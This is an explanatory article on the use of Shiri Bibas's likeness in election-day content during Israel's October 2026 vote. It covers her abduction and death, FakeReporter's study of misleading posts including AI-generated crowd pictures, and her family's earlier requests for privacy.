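# The use of Shiri Bibas's likeness in Israeli election content, October 2026

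## Who was Shiri Bibas, and what was at stake in Israel's October 2026 election?

Shiri Bibas (née Silberman) was an Israeli mother of two. Palestinian militants abducted her from her home on 7 October 2023, when she was 32, and she died in captivity in the Gaza Strip. On 27 October 2026 Israel held its first general election since the 7 October attack. The next day FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts and false content online, published a study of misleading election-day posts. Raphael Kahan (2026) covered the study for the Israeli news site ynet. The article, *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never were, ballots that nobody spoiled"), lists the use of Bibas's likeness among the study's findings.

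### Abduction, captivity and death

Shiri Bibas lived in Nir Oz, a kibbutz, or small communal village, close to the Gaza border, with her husband Yarden, 34, and their sons Ariel, four, and Kfir, nine months. The family was in its safe room when gunmen reached the house that morning. Yarden went out, reportedly to draw the gunmen away from his wife and children, and militants took him to Gaza on a motorcycle. Another group took Shiri and the boys later in the day. Her parents, Yossi and Margit Silberman, also died in the attack on the kibbutz.

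The family never saw each other again. Hamas, the Islamist movement that led the attack, held Yarden. A smaller armed group, the Mujahideen Brigades, reportedly held Shiri and the children. Israelis expected the three of them home during the truce of late November 2023, when Hamas released other women and children. Instead, Hamas announced that Shiri and the children were dead and offered to return their bodies together with Yarden. Israel called the announcement unverified and insisted on getting the living women back first. Hamas held Yarden for 484 days and freed him on 1 February 2025 under a new ceasefire.

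On 20 February 2025 Hamas handed over four coffins from a stage in the Gazan city of Khan Younis. Hamas said they held Shiri Bibas, her sons Ariel and Kfir, and Oded Lifshitz, an 84-year-old peace activist also taken from Nir Oz. Israeli examiners identified the two boys and Lifshitz, but the remaining body matched neither Shiri Bibas nor any other hostage. Ghermezian's *Aunt of Kfir and Ariel Bibas Says Family Not Seeking Revenge* quotes an army statement describing it as "an anonymous, unidentified body". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused Hamas of breaking the ceasefire deal. Hamas conceded there might have been a mistake and blamed Israeli bombing for mixing up remains. It delivered another body the next day, and DNA tests confirmed it was hers. Her family buried her and her sons in a single casket on 26 February, beside her parents.

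Israel says their captors murdered all three in November 2023, while Hamas says an Israeli air strike killed them. Neither side has published evidence, though Israel says it has shared its evidence with international partners.

### How the family became a symbol

Footage of the abduction spread within days. It shows Shiri Bibas looking terrified and clutching two red-haired children while armed men stand around her. A still from it became one of the best-known pictures of the attack. Kfir was the youngest hostage, so the family also came to represent everyone the militants had taken. By February 2025, the mother and her boys "had become symbols of Israel's hostage ordeal", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Family accuses Netanyahu of ‘abandoning’ Shiri Bibas and sons*.

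Orange, the colour of the boys' hair, came to symbolise the family. In December 2023 Israeli embassies lit their buildings orange or displayed pictures of the family. Hundreds of people in orange gathered in Tel Aviv in January 2024 for Kfir's first birthday, and President Isaac Herzog showed the child's photograph at the World Economic Forum that week. Israel later dated Kfir's death to about two months before the birthday. In August 2024 a protester outside Herzog's private home posed as Shiri Bibas in the still and used a cardboard sign to ask where the family was. On the day of the funeral thousands of Israelis lined the route, and the Empire State Building and the Brandenburg Gate were lit orange.

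Orange already had a political meaning for some Israelis. Opponents of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza had worn it to protest the planned evacuation of Gush Katif, a bloc of settlements there. Keti Shitrit, a member of parliament for Netanyahu's Likud party, drew the parallel on Channel 14, a television channel aligned with the prime minister.

Israeli voters who see her picture therefore think of 7 October, the hostages and two dead children before they read any accompanying text. Its political meaning is much less settled. It can stand for the cruelty of Hamas, and so for a hard line on Gaza and distrust of anyone who might compromise. It can equally stand for the state's failure to defend a family and then to bring it home, which is how her sister-in-law Ofri Bibas Levy spoke of it when she told Netanyahu that there was "no forgiveness for abandoning them". Hamas had also used the dead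 at the handover in Khan Younis, where the coffins stood in front of a poster that showed the four with Netanyahu as a vampire and blamed him for their deaths. Several sides had therefore already claimed her image before it was used in election content.

### The election of 27 October 2026

Israelis vote for party lists, which win seats in the 120-seat Knesset, the parliament, in proportion to their votes. No party comes near the 61 seats needed for a majority, so parties campaign in blocs. Netanyahu, who was prime minister on the day of the attack and still in office three years later, led a bloc of nationalist and religious parties. His main challenger was Gadi Eisenkot, a former head of the military whose son died fighting in Gaza in 2023. Eisenkot's new party, Yashar, led an alliance of left-wing, centrist and right-wing parties united mainly by wanting to replace Netanyahu.

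Responsibility for the 7 October attack was an issue throughout the campaign. Israelis disagreed about how the state should investigate the attack, and *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* (Ifrah, 2026) reported that foreign influence campaigns might try to deepen that division. Netanyahu's critics charged that he had deliberately helped Hamas stay in power in Gaza, which he vehemently denies. Six days before the vote, Eisenkot played on this charge in a birthday video for Netanyahu, in which an AI-generated Hamas fighter in a tunnel thanks the man who has protected the movement for 20 years. *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that Achiya Schatz, a co-founder of FakeReporter, named claims of treason inside the security services among the campaign's most widely shared conspiracy theories. Those claims, if true, would shift much of the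 blame from the elected government to the officers who served under it.

Hostages' relatives became part of the campaign, some whether or not they wanted to. The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) describes an image captioned "It is us or them" that appeared on 20 October on an unofficial Facebook page for Likud supporters. It contrasted the mothers of two former hostages, showing Talik Gvili, a Likud candidate, calm before an Israeli flag and Einav Zangauker, a vocal critic of Netanyahu, frenzied among protesters tinted red.

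Neither bloc looked sure of winning 61 seats, and Eisenkot's might need the support of parties representing Israel's Arab citizens to govern. Netanyahu's camp also made this a central warning, using AI-made clips in which Jewish opposition politicians pull off masks to reveal Arab candidates.

Most television polls had put the opposition bloc ahead and Yashar first among the parties. The count went the other way on both points, although it did not give Netanyahu a majority. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026) and Globes' *Count complete* (2026) give the same distribution of seats:

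| Bloc | Parties and seats | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's bloc | Likud 27, United Torah Judaism 7, Otzma Yehudit 7, Shas 6, Religious Zionist Party 6 | 53 |
| Opposition bloc | Yashar 21, B'Yachad 12, Democrats 8, Yisrael Beytenu 7 | 48 |
| Arab parties | Joint List 11, Ra'am 8 | 19 |

The parties of the governing coalition held 68 seats in the outgoing Knesset, according to Prokerala's *Israel election results* (2026). Turnout was 77.9 per cent, the highest in decades. The Arab parties rose from ten seats to a record 19. Voters cast about 5.56 million valid ballots, or roughly 46,000 for each seat.

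Doubts about the vote began before the count was over. Justice Noam Sohlberg, chair of the Central Elections Committee, asked the Shin Bet security service to investigate suspicions that foreign money had funded efforts to raise or lower Arab turnout. The committee, which runs Knesset elections and rules on complaints about election propaganda, later stated that the integrity of voting at the polling stations had been preserved.

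The result left the Arab parties holding the balance of power. Azulay's *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* (2026) reports that 67 lawmakers recommended Eisenkot to form a government. That number equals the opposition and Arab seats combined. Herzog gave him the mandate on 8 November. Both Arab parties had backed him, but this did not commit them to joining his coalition (The Jerusalem Post, *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knesset mandate from President Isaac Herzog*, 2026). Eisenkot had until the night of 6 December to announce a government or ask for 14 more days. According to Lubell's *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era* (2026), if he could not build a broad coalition, he planned to swear in a minority government and enlarge it later, or call another election if that failed. Early that evening, he had still not decided which announcement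 to make (Israel National News, *As mandate nears expiry, Eisenkot weighs seeking more time to form government*, 2026).

### Four terms

A disputed image from this campaign was not necessarily made with AI, even though AI-generated pictures were common.

A likeness is any recognisable depiction of a person, whether a real photograph, an altered one or a wholly generated image, voice or video. The real photograph of Kfir that Herzog held up at the World Economic Forum was a likeness. Kahan's Hebrew word for the Shiri Bibas content, *demut*, means a figure or image and is just as broad, so it leaves unclear whether the content used a photograph or a computer-generated depiction.

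On election day, Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report with a picture of crowds at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab city in northern Israel. FakeReporter's researchers concluded that the picture was AI-generated.

The term "deepfake" is narrower and means AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. In *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not only deepfakes"), Avi Blizovsky (2026) gives the example of 2024 phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters, in which a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for the general election.

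Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to mislead people; without that intent, it is usually called misinformation. During Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025, a network of fake accounts called Isnad circulated doctored pictures of burning buildings to exaggerate the damage in Israel and lower morale there. Disinformation doesn't require AI, since someone can put a false caption on an old, genuine photograph. A deepfake may also deceive nobody if everyone recognises it as a joke.

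### FakeReporter

FakeReporter, the group that found the Shiri Bibas content, has its origins in a 2020 demonstration on Balfour Street in Jerusalem, the site of the prime minister's residence. A far-right mob attacked Schatz while he was live-streaming the protest. When he went to the police, they asked for hard drives, although the footage was publicly available online. According to New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter*, the episode convinced him that the police could not cope with digital threats and led to the organisation's creation. Three activist groups launched FakeReporter together, and it then became a separate charity with Schatz as chief executive. Its staff and volunteers investigate suspicious accounts and posts that members of the public send in. In its first two years it had five employees and a few dozen volunteers.

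Its start-up money came from the New Israel Fund, a foundation that supports liberal civil-society groups in Israel. Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter* records that the fund also passes on a grant from a British foundation. A Likud voter could fairly ask whether a watchdog that has these backers and began at a protest against Netanyahu scrutinizes all political camps equally.

Its record partly answers that question, since several of its domestic cases do concern the right. It exposed as fake a popular Twitter account that promoted Netanyahu and his allies, and Twitter removed the account, according to the New Israel Fund. Before the 2026 election it reported more than 100 invented Instagram profiles that praised the far-right minister Itamar Ben-Gvir. But the profiles also attacked Channel 14 and Bezalel Smotrich, another far-right leader, so exposing them helped one part of the right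 against another. In the summer of 2026, an account in the name of "Daniel Omer" posted a picture wishing Netanyahu the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the executed Romanian dictator. Netanyahu's supporters spread it as proof of incitement by his opponents. FakeReporter linked the account to an Iranian influence operation, which cleared the Israeli left of the post but also confirmed that Netanyahu's camp had not invented the threat to him.

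FakeReporter has also investigated pro-Israel propaganda. In 2024 it helped expose a covert Israeli campaign aimed at the American public and lawmakers, which Schatz called "just simply stupid" (Michigan Public, 2024). *Gazawood* (Métézeau, 2025) drew on FakeReporter's research into an account that claims to expose Palestinian fakery from Gaza. FakeReporter judged only 5.75 per cent of the account's debunkings credible.

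Detecting a fake is easier than identifying who made it. In the Instagram case, FakeReporter pointed to the accounts that the profiles followed, links with people in the campaign of Ben-Gvir's party, and similarities to an earlier network. Blizovsky regards such patterns as good grounds for suspecting an influence network, which is a set of accounts that are run together but pose as unconnected people. These patterns do not prove who ordered or paid for the network.

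## What did FakeReporter report about her likeness, and who made and shared the content?

FakeReporter listed the use of Shiri Bibas's likeness among the misleading content that circulated on election day. Almost nothing else about it is confirmed. Kahan's article, the only known news coverage of it, mentions it in the summary under the headline and in the opening paragraph without describing it. FakeReporter's other findings are much better documented, and they narrow somewhat what the Bibas content could have been.

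### The Bibas content

It is unconfirmed whether the content showed a real photograph of her, an altered one or an AI-generated picture, or whether it was a still image at all. In his opening paragraph, Kahan lists three findings: AI images that the prime minister spread, the use of Bibas's likeness, and a network linked to Iran. He uses the word "AI" only for the prime minister's images, but this is weak evidence about whether her likeness was AI-generated, since a one-line mention omits most details.

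The content was presumably in circulation on 27 October, election day, because the study covers that day. Someone may have made it earlier, since at least one other item in the study was an old falsehood that an account posted again. Kahan places other items on X and Telegram, but the platform that carried this one is unconfirmed.

The wording of the content and what it urged voters to do or believe are also unconfirmed. According to Kahan, the false campaigns in the study were meant to sway public opinion, frighten voters and undermine trust in the true results. A picture of Bibas could serve any of these aims, for either bloc.

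It is also unclear what FakeReporter objected to. The content may have included a false statement, such as an invented quotation or an endorsement she never gave. Or it may have paired a genuine photograph with a party slogan, which would offend many people but not necessarily deceive anyone. A false or misleading element is more likely because the content appears in a study of disinformation, but that does not show what the element was.

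Who made the content, who shared it and how many people saw it are also unconfirmed, though the study's totals allow a rough estimate of its audience. FakeReporter put the combined exposure of the misleading posts at more than 3 million views. One post accounted for more than 2 million of these and another for hundreds of thousands. If the total was close to 3 million and included the Bibas content, then that content and all the remaining items together had well under a million views.

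### What else the study found

Much of the study concerns attempts to present Arab citizens' voting as a threat. The Sakhnin crowd picture, which FakeReporter judged to be wholly AI-generated, accompanied a Channel 14 report of "unusual loads" at polling stations in Arab communities. Netanyahu shared the report on X, and his post drew the 2 million views. Those who amplified it included Almog Cohen, a member of parliament from the governing coalition, and the broadcaster Yinon Magal.

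In another post that day, Netanyahu issued an "emergency call" to vote Likud. He wrote that turnout was higher than usual among Arab citizens and low among right-wing voters.

Two smaller items also concerned minority voters. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers, "Israel News Without Censorship", claimed that leaders of the Arab party Ra'am had brought a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. Kahan calls the story a baseless invention. An X account named "Melukadim news" claimed that Sheikh Muwafaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze minority, had told his community to vote Likud. That claim, which others had already debunked, distorted an old message in which Tarif thanked Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria.

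Other posts attacked the voting process. Israelis vote by placing a printed party slip in an envelope, so a party could lose votes if its slips were damaged. Netanyahu shared a second Channel 14 report, which alleged that people had spoiled the slips of right-wing parties. It came with a photograph of a crumpled slip and a call for voters to check theirs, and it drew hundreds of thousands of views. The Central Elections Committee replied that a thorough check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling and that officials were dealing with isolated incidents immediately. It did not deny that some slips had been damaged, so the photograph may well be real.

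The claims continued after the polls closed. On 28 October FakeReporter warned on X that government supporters were citing "illogical" turnout figures in Arab towns as proof of fraud, bribery or foreign interference. It named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the biggest spreaders of these unfounded claims.

A second watchdog, The Seventh Eye, had reached a similar view before voting ended. In an article published on the afternoon of election day, *נתניהו מביא לשיא את הקמפיין השקרי על "גניבת הבחירות"* ("Netanyahu brings the false 'stolen election' campaign to its peak"), Shuki Tausig (2026) argued that Channel 14 had laid the groundwork for a false story of rigged elections by accusing political rivals and eroding trust in the Central Elections Committee and its chair. The Seventh Eye is not neutral, and it routinely calls Netanyahu "the accused prime minister", a reference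 to his criminal trial. But Tausig's article came out a day before FakeReporter's study, so it separately supports the finding that the fraud claims were part of a longer effort.

Kahan includes no reply from Netanyahu, Likud or Channel 14 to the findings on the crowd picture and the ballot slips. It is therefore unclear whether Netanyahu knew the crowd was artificial when he shared the picture.

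### One crowd picture or two

EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), which relies on the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives a different location from Sakhnin, which is in the north. It reports that Netanyahu placed the voters in his picture in Rahat, in the south. The Joint List, an alliance of Arab parties, called the image fabricated.

The two accounts agree on most other points. In both, Netanyahu shared a picture of a crowd of Arab voters on election day, and his critics identified it as AI-generated. He may have shared one picture that someone later assigned to the wrong city, or he may have shared two. Kahan describes only one, but his opening paragraph refers to AI "images", which slightly favours two. Comparing the original posts would show which is correct.

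The picture may also have had more than one purpose, given the Joint List's objection. Netanyahu's own posts used Arab turnout to alarm right-wing voters into going to the polls, while the Joint List feared that some Arab voters might stay at home if they thought turnout was already high.

The claim behind the fabricated picture was partly true, but the picture left out how turnout in Arab towns compared with turnout in Jewish towns. Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List lawmaker, said in a video that day that turnout in Arab towns had risen above past levels, but that turnout in Jewish towns was still much higher.

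Netanyahu also shared a photograph of Tibi beside a bus, which Tibi had posted days earlier, and linked the bus to the transport of voters. EconoTimes does not suggest that anyone altered the photograph. If the connection was misleading, the new context alone could make it so. Someone could have used a photograph of Bibas in the same way without AI.

### The network linked to Iran

In his opening paragraph, Kahan refers to a network infrastructure linked to Iran, but the summary under the headline mentions only suspected Iranian interference. The summary's weaker wording is safer to rely on, since a link can mean anything from shared technical infrastructure to direct control by the Iranian state.

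The suspicion was plausible, because researchers and officials had been warning of such activity for months. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) described a FakeReporter and Brandeis Institute study of networks from Iran, Russia and Qatar that used fake profiles to spread divisive messages in Israel. Five days before the vote, *מיליונים נחשפו לתכנים המסיתים שלה - ואז התגלתה האמת* ("Millions saw her inflammatory content, and then the truth came out"; Guterzon, 2026) covered another report, which mapped influence efforts by Iran, the Isnad network and the Russian operation Doppelgänger. Guterzon describes Isnad as identified with the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

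According to Rad (2026), in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*, the Shin Bet then had some fake social-media accounts removed days before the election, after consulting the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. The agency said that a foreign campaign was trying to sow division and weaken national resolve. Researchers told Rad that the most dangerous period might come after the polls closed.

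Two reports after the election described a different kind of account. Radio Farda (2026), a Persian-language broadcaster funded by the United States, relayed a finding by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that a network of fake Iranian accounts had encouraged Israelis on election day to support Netanyahu. Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) put the number of accounts in the hundreds. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an obvious interest in showing that Iranians who praise Netanyahu online are not real. Radio Farda has no such interest, but both broadcasters may be repeating Haaretz, in which case they count as one source.

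An operator in Iran who poses as an Israeli hides foreign involvement in a domestic argument, whereas an account that poses as Iranian could be run from anywhere. There is no evidence that the accounts in the Haaretz finding belonged to the network that FakeReporter linked to Iran, or that either group was connected to the Bibas content.

### Why the list of spreaders does not identify who was behind it

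Kahan writes that politicians, online influencers and media channels spread the misleading posts, but he is describing the study's material as a whole. In the cases he details, the prime minister and Channel 14 spread the crowd picture, an anonymous Telegram channel spread the truck item, and a partisan X account spread the Tarif claim. These cases don't show who spread the Bibas content, which may have come from someone the study mentions nowhere else.

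Even if someone were confirmed to have shared the content, that person would not necessarily have made it. The crowd picture has the clearest trail in the study, from a Channel 14 report to Netanyahu and then to his allies, but Kahan does not identify who generated it.

Motive is also weak evidence of who made the content. In an article written before the election, Blizovsky warned that there was no basis for attributing videos that tell people not to bother voting to Likud or any other party merely because low turnout might help it. If the Bibas content attacked Netanyahu over the hostages, his opponents would have had a motive to make it, but so would a foreign network that wanted Israelis to quarrel. If it supported a harder line on Gaza, a party might have made it, or a supporter might have made it unasked. A week before the vote, the picture of the two hostages' mothers appeared on an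 unofficial page for Likud supporters.

To get better evidence of who made a picture, researchers can search for the earliest copy and compare versions for cropping, added text and signs of re-uploading. The earliest surviving copy gives them an account to investigate, though the original may have been deleted or posted in a private chat group.

That account's history could then narrow the possibilities. Blizovsky suggests checking when an account opened, whether it has the varied past of a real person, and whether dozens of others posted identical wording within minutes. He considers these signs together because no single one is enough. Patterns among accounts can also expose a network without revealing who pays for it, as with the pro-Ben-Gvir profiles that Ettinger (2026) covered in *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* a month before the election.

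A takedown notice could provide stronger evidence, because platforms hold data that outsiders cannot see, including login locations and the devices that accounts share. If a platform or the Shin Bet listed the Bibas content among the posts of a network it had removed, the listing would tie the content to a known operation. Nothing in the removals before the election refers to her. The most direct evidence would be an admission from the person who made the content or from a campaign worker who commissioned it, ideally supported by the original file.

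### How reliable the findings are

Kahan reports FakeReporter's conclusion that the Sakhnin picture was entirely artificial, but does not explain how FakeReporter reached it. The method matters because common tests for AI images are weaker than many people assume. Blizovsky points out that odd fingers or badly synchronised lips do not prove AI generation, since ordinary editing, compression and poor recording can cause similar flaws. Automated detectors can flag real content as fake and miss fake content, especially when a file has been compressed or edited, and he advises treating their results as a clue that needs confirmation from another source.

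Such confirmation is fairly easy to get for a picture of a named place on a known day. Researchers can compare the building and street with photographs of the real polling station, look for an earlier copy online, and ask people who were there. The Joint List's complaint offers some support for FakeReporter's verdict if both concerned the same picture, although the alliance was a rival of Netanyahu and had its own reasons to object. No evidence has emerged that the crowd was real.

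If the content used a picture of Bibas, an image search could quickly show whether someone had copied or altered a frame from the widely known footage of her abduction. If the search found no match, the picture might be AI-generated, or it might be a family photograph that had never been online. An AI label would not show whether the message was honest either, because, as Blizovsky notes, content marked as AI-made can be truthful and unmarked content can be false. EconoTimes illustrated its article about the fabricated crowd with an AI-generated portrait of Netanyahu and said so in the caption.

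FakeReporter's figure of 3 million views does not mean that more than half of the 5.56 million people who cast valid ballots saw the posts. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not that person reads it, and can count the same person more than once. A total across several posts will count many people repeatedly, and can include journalists, opponents and people abroad who had no vote. The Telegram channel's 123,000 followers are a measure of how many people might have received the story about the truck, not how many saw it.

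People who see a post also do not necessarily believe it. FakeReporter had earlier documented a deepfake in which the television commentator Ehud Yaari appeared to praise Netanyahu. Copies of the video drew more than 250,000 views, 7,000 likes and 2,000 shares, and many of the people who commented treated it as genuine. Those comments are better evidence of deception than a view count because they show how some viewers reacted but, as Blizovsky stresses, they do not show that anyone changed their vote. People share political posts out of anger or mockery as well as agreement, and party loyalty, security and the economy all affect how they vote.

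The election result cannot fill this gap. Likud finished first after trailing in most polls, which might suggest that Netanyahu's warnings about Arab turnout worked. But the Arab parties also won a record 19 seats, which might suggest that the warnings failed to discourage Arab voters or even provoked them to vote. Both outcomes could have had other causes. To isolate the effect of a post, researchers would need a controlled experiment, surveys of the same voters over time, or behavioural data comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not.

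In *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* ("The first AI election is over. What did we learn from it?"), Einhorn (2026) reviewed the parties' AI-made pictures and videos for the fact-checking desk of the newspaper Globes and found that those who published more did not always get a bigger response. There is no confirmed view count for the Bibas content, so a similar analysis is not yet possible.

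## How did her family and the public respond?

No public response to the October 2026 content is known from Shiri Bibas's relatives, including her husband Yarden, his sister Ofri Bibas Levy and Shiri's sister Dana Silberman-Sitton, or from the family's lawyers. No statement is known from Kibbutz Nir Oz, any politician or party, or the Hostages and Missing Families Forum, a campaign group that issued several of the family's earlier statements. Kahan quotes nobody on the subject. The closest thing to a public reaction is that FakeReporter listed the item among its findings.

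This silence is weak evidence of what the relatives think. Kahan's article came out a day after the vote, so it could not include any later reply. The relatives may never have seen the content, or may have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to it. They may also have acted in private, since getting material removed need not leave a public trace. In February 2025 their lawyer, Dana Pugach, said that unauthorised posts and news items had forced the family to monitor social networks and media outlets and get material removed, according to Israel National News.

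The Central Elections Committee and the Joint List did reply to other election-day posts. But both had a direct stake in the vote, and those posts had large audiences, which the Bibas content may not have had.

The relatives' known statements about public use of the three deaths date from early 2025 and were made in response to other events, mainly speeches by Netanyahu and disclosures by officials. They show what the family had asked for by then, but not how it viewed the election content.

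### The dispute of February 2025

The dispute began on Friday 21 February, the day after Hamas handed over the four coffins. Daniel Hagari, the Israeli army's spokesman, said on television that captors had killed Ariel and Kfir with their bare hands and then tried to hide it. According to Ynetnews' *IDF*, he added that Yarden Bibas wanted the entire world to know how his children had died.

Bibas Levy issued a statement the same day, in response to the identification of the boys and the news that the body in the fourth coffin was not Shiri's. In the statement, which Kveller's *The Bibas Family* gives in full, she told Netanyahu that there was no forgiveness for abandoning Shiri and the boys. She said that the state had been responsible for returning them alive and that he had not even apologized to the family. She added that the family was "not seeking revenge now", asked President Donald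 Trump to help free the remaining hostages, and requested privacy. Kveller contrasts her words with many commentators' calls for revenge.

On Saturday 22 February, after examiners had identified Shiri's body, the family asked people to stop publishing any details, including how the captors had treated the bodies. The Journal's *Israel has not provided any details on killing of Shiri Bibas* quotes their statement, in which Yarden and the family said they wanted the world to know that this was murder, "without delving into any specifics". They also said they had received no such details from official sources.

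At a graduation ceremony for combat officers the next day, Sunday 23 February, Netanyahu held up a photograph of Shiri and the boys and described how the children had died. He asked the officers to remember "what we are fighting for and against whom we are fighting", in Fox News's translation. According to The Jerusalem Post, someone in the audience asked, "Why didn't you bring them back?", and others cheered the question.

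The family sent a cease-and-desist letter to Netanyahu and other officials after that speech, according to Firstpost, which cites ynet. Middle East Eye's *Bibas family demands Israeli government stops using captives' deaths in public* reports that Pugach approached Netanyahu, the foreign ministry and senior officers on Monday 24 February. This approach was probably the letter. Netanyahu therefore showed the photograph before he received the letter but after the family's public request of 22 February.

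Netanyahu described the killings again on 25 February, this time after the letter, in a video address to a summit of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group in the United States. Jewish Virtual Library's *Prime Minister Netanyahu's Remarks at the AIPAC Congressional Summit* (2025) confirms the date and occasion.

Bibas Levy responded on Facebook that day. She called the disclosures "abuse for its own sake" of a family that had already been through 16 months of hell, and said her one message to everyone was "just shut up". She also criticized news outlets, social-media users and people who argue Israel's case abroad. According to VOI's *Bibas's Family Asks PM Natanyahu To Be Silent*, she said the authorities had not finished their report on the killings, so the family was learning details from the media and even from the prime minister. The funeral took place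 the next day.

### What the letter covered

The letter concerned details of the deaths. None of the passages that news outlets quoted from it, and none of their summaries, mentions photographs.

Reed and Blumenthal (2025), writing for The Grayzone, a website strongly hostile to Israel's government, quote the letter. In it, the lawyers object to the release of "confidential and sensitive information" and say that "only the family has the right to decide" whether and how others use it. They complain of repeated inquiries from the foreign ministry and the government's information service, which they describe as "satisfying the public's voyeuristic instinct". They also ask officials not to contact the family or the professionals examining the bodies. According to Reed and Blumenthal, the family threatened legal action if the government did not comply.

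Pugach set out the same limits in her public appeal. According to Israel National News, she said only the family would decide whether to release details of the murders, the victims' condition and the examination results, and if so, which details and when. She also asked the public not to share "harsh, offensive and private details".

Middle East Eye describes the demand more broadly, as a call to stop publishing "information about them" and to stop using the deaths for political gain. Pugach's words partly support that reading, since she objected to pressure on the family to let others exploit the murders "for so-called public purposes". But that objection was her reason for the demand, which was that officials leave decisions about the details to the family.

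The lawyers wrote just after Netanyahu had held up the photograph in front of an audience of officers, yet no account of their letter includes a request that he not do it again. They may have considered the picture acceptable, or they may have left it aside because they thought the details were much more urgent. Either way, the letter is poor evidence that the family had forbidden politicians to show her face.

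### Why officials spoke about the deaths, and what critics said

Hagari presented his account as a rebuttal of Hamas's air-strike claim, based on forensic findings and intelligence. The dispute was about the manner of death, so an official who said only "murder", as the family preferred, would have given the conclusion without the grounds for it. But the details could not settle the dispute for outsiders while the evidence behind them stayed unpublished, so the family lost privacy for fairly weak proof.

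Israel's mission to the United Nations raised the "particularly horrific case" of the Bibas family with the Secretary-General and the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 21 February 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). The Embassy of Israel called the family's tragedy "a stark reminder of Hamas's true nature". It also accused Hamas of exploiting the family's suffering for psychological warfare, including by forcing Yarden to appear in a video after telling him that his wife and children were dead. On 23 February, Netanyahu said he wanted new officers to remember why they were fighting.

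The accusation of exploitation predated the letter. Shehada (2025), in *Is Israel Weaponizing the Tragic Deaths of the Bibas Children?*, accused Netanyahu and his allies of putting the family at the centre of a "pro-war PR campaign" while knowing that an Israeli strike might have killed the mother and children. He published the article on 31 January, three weeks before the bodies were returned, so he was criticising the earlier campaign, not the speeches that Bibas Levy condemned.

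The relatives agreed with such critics only in part. They blamed the captors for the deaths and wanted the world to know it. Bibas Levy also rebuked a journalist who had accused the media of using the tragedy for propaganda, saying that outsiders found it easy to speak for the family. The Truth International reports that she had been in the room with Hagari, and that she said Yarden and the family had approved every word of the official statement, but nothing more.

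Hagari said that Yarden wanted the world to know how the boys had died, but a day later the family asked that no specifics be given. Her reply largely resolves this apparent contradiction. The family had accepted one agreed account and objected when Netanyahu and others kept adding to it or repeating it in their own words. It remains unclear how much Yarden wanted to disclose at first. Hagari's version of the conversation is second-hand, and the fuller quotation in i24NEWS is more emphatic than anything the family published.

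### Where the relatives differed

The relatives' public statements differ in tone, though no open disagreement among them is on record. Bibas Levy blamed Netanyahu most directly. Yarden wrote to Netanyahu during the shiva, the seven days of mourning after a burial, and the lawmaker Chili Tropper read aloud from the letter. According to World Israel News, Yarden wrote that his wife and sons "could and should have been saved", and that on the morning of 7 October the state "was not in Nir Oz". Another passage, published in The Jerusalem Post and apparently from the same letter, is more conciliatory. Its writer had "no interest in settling scores over the past" and asked the country's leaders whether they woke up each day to divide Israelis or to strengthen them.

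Silberman-Sitton, Shiri's sister and closest surviving relative by birth after their parents were murdered, said much less in public. When Hamas freed Yarden, she told reporters that the family refused to live with uncertainty about Shiri and the children and demanded answers, according to Kveller. Later she and Yarden signed a statement thanking the public and asking people to respect the family's choice of a private funeral. She did not mention the use of Shiri's picture in either statement. The best-known objections therefore come from Shiri's sister-in-law and from lawyers acting for the family as a whole.

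### Uses of her picture that the family approved

Shiri's relatives had themselves made her face public. A photograph in The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu blames IDF* shows Bibas Levy posing with a picture of the captive family on 14 February 2024, after representatives of hostages' families had submitted legal filings to the International Criminal Court. Shiri's cousin Yifat Zailer showed pictures of all four to an Associated Press photographer at her home in January 2025, according to the caption in Israel Hayom's *Online grief* (2025). Free Malaysia Today illustrated its report on the family's accusations against Netanyahu with a portrait of Shiri credited to the hostage families' forum. Even the Israel National News report on Pugach's appeal for privacy carried a picture of Shiri and the boys that came from the family.

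These pictures were political in the broad sense that they put pressure on Hamas, foreign governments and Israel's own leaders to bring the hostages home, but none was used to seek votes for a party.

After the funeral, Yarden used her picture as a memorial. About two months after his release, he posted an Instagram video of his proposal to Shiri, their wedding and the births of their sons (Ynetnews, *Yarden Bibas shares heartbreaking video of family life before October 7*). Israel Hayom (2025) embedded it from an account called "Remember Bibas". Posting the video made it easy for anyone to copy frames from it, but did not amount to permission to use them in a campaign.

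Strangers had also been sharing material from Shiri's life with no evident political aim. Israel Hayom reported that while examiners were still identifying the bodies, social-media users found an old post she had written in a popular Facebook group and shared it in mourning. There is no record of the family objecting to this.

### How far the earlier requests reach

The 2025 requests were explicitly about information on how three people died, and her relatives themselves used her picture and her death to argue with the government. The requests therefore did not rule out every political use of her image.

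Most of them do share a narrower principle, that the family should decide. Bibas Levy wrote that public diplomacy was possible if it was respectful and "in coordination with the family". She separately complained that the family had not approved a list issued by Netanyahu's office, for which he blamed the army. Netanyahu's office told ministers that the relatives wanted no ministers or Knesset members at the funeral or the shiva, according to Ynetnews' *Bibas funeral set for Wednesday; family invites public to join procession*. That request covered the opposition as well as the government, so it is hard to read as a protest against Netanyahu alone.

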